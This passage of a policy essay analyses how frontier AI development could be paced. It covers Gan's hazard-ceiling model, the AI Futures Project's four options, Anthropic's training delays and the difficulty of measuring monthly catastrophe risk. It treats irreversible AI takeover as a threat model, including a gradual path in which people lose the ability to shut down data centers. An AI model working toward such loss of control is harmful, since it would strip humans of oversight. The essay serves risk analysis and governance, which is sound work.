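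The ceiling also limits total risk less than it seems to. A hazard that stayed at 0.0492 for all 30 months would give a 77% probability of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75% at full speed. The much lower figures above come from learning early, not from the ceiling itself.

Gan simulates a company that meets the ceiling in a more obvious way, by slowing down whenever the hazard reaches the limit and moving the spare computing power to safety. At the fitted productivity, it finishes a year late with a 64.5% risk. At a quarter of that productivity, it finishes more than six years late with a 98.6% risk, compared with 97.9% at full speed. It obeys the ceiling every month, but over the longer period the small monthly risks add up to more than the risk at full speed. A limit on the total hazard would avoid this, as Gan suggests, but it would also need a minimum productivity.

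### Where the numbers come from

Several of the main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, supplies five of them:

- Full-speed development between the two milestones takes 18 months.
- It carries a 75% risk of irreversible AI takeover.
- Regulation based on risk assessments could reduce that to about 40% without losing the lead to China.
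- There are three leading companies.
- China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

The group said it was "highly uncertain" about how fast AI would develop and how hard it would be to align, and it offered the first four figures only as an example. Gan added assumptions about how computing power grows, how companies divide it and how danger rises with capability. Gan also treated the regulation as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, and used the fall in risk from 75% to 40% to calculate the productivity of safety research.

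The 0.57 is therefore a fraction of a figure nobody has measured. If the same pause reduced the risk only to 60%, productivity would be about 0.43 of Gan's fitted value, too low to keep both promises.

Gan reran the example with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, and the two thresholds stayed at 0.57 and 0.69. But the ceiling fell in proportion to the risk, to 0.0018 a month in the 5% case, so the result would interest a skeptic only if they wanted a far stricter limit.

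Productivity is also the only quantity that Gan's guarantee treats as unknown. If the final system might be twice as dangerous as the model assumes, the minimum productivity rises from 0.57 to 0.67. A regulator unsure about the growth of computing power or the rival's speed would have to allow for those too.

### Pacing in practice

The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals about a week after employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which complained that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately. The group suggested four options, starting with the easiest:

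1. Pause work on more capable AI temporarily, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Require companies to use at least, say, 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish.
3. Let companies use AI models in AI research only if the models finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Cap the risk that each company creates, for example at 1% a month, with independent assessors estimating it.

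It recommended choosing the second or the third, but not both, and considered the fourth ideal if regulators could run it well. It also acknowledged that a 1% monthly limit is enormously high. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Companies have so far done much less. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for improving AI more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, as Anthropic's chief executive, he announced that the company was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei would like a law to set this second wait at 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it.

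*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The next table gives the median estimates for the waiting periods, assuming that companies keep to them throughout.

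| Wait before using each new model in research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. All of these delays are much shorter than the 12 months in Gan's example or the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain in September. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometers an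 hour.

But the length of a delay isn't all that matters, because in Gan's model a delay protects people through the safety knowledge it produces. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could increase safety knowledge even if the dates hardly change, and the forecasters' estimates of delay don't measure this effect.

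### Thresholds or fixed delays?

Most of these measures would not make a launch depend on evidence that it was safe.

| Measure | What lets development continue | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Regulators have another option ready | Threshold, but for procedure instead of safety |
| Minimum shares of computing power | It continues throughout, more slowly | Neither |
| Nine-month wait for each model | Nine months pass | Fixed delay |
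| Monthly risk cap | The estimated risk is below the cap | Exit threshold |
| Gan's two promises | The hazard is below the ceiling, but the deadline also applies | Exit threshold with a time limit |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Fourteen days pass | Fixed delay |

Anthropic's training delay is harder to classify. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which says the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" before training its next generation of models. The passage names the month when training will start but gives no test for whether the company has reached that standard. An outsider can therefore check only the date, although the standard sounds like an exit threshold.

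Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Under this condition, development continues unless it is shown to be dangerous, whereas under a risk cap a company must show that the risk is low before it continues.

### Who could measure a monthly hazard?

Nobody can measure a company's monthly risk of catastrophe by counting failures. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1% a month, we would need to observe about 298 months without a catastrophe. Three companies would take more than eight years to accumulate that many months between them, and their systems would have changed completely by then.

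The AI Futures Project would instead give independent assessors the same access as employees and take a weighted average of their forecasts. This again raises the problem of how to pool expert opinion, since the average could be above the cap while the median was below it. A regulator using maxmin expected utility would follow the most pessimistic assessor whose estimate it couldn't rule out.

The assessors must also agree on what they are forecasting. The AI Futures Project notes that a takeover could happen in many small steps, from a chief executive losing the ability to turn off a data center to the deaths of more than a billion people. Governments might lose the power to intervene long before the later steps. The group also notes that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gave no numerical estimates in a recent risk report on AI companies.

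By November, members of the group had turned against using risk assessments to set the pace for now. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to make judgments with no principled basis while companies pressed them to approve, so they could approve dangerous projects or delay safe ones for too long. Westover prefers simple limits on AI research while scientists develop better methods of risk assessment.

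Auditors could check computing power more easily. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how they divide their computing power, that independent auditors verify the figures, and that no company use more than 15% of it to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that starting this in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. Auditors would still have to decide which research makes AI more capable, and Larsen and Dean admit that many cases are unclear.

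A limit on computing power makes the length of the delay fairly predictable but leaves the risk unknown. Gan simulates a version of the second option in which companies spend 25% of their computing power on safety research, 7.7% on making AI more capable, and the rest on serving customers. Development then finishes a year late however productive safety research is. At the fitted productivity, the risk falls by 59 percentage points. If safety research achieves nothing, the risk rises by 5 points because companies operate dangerous systems for longer.
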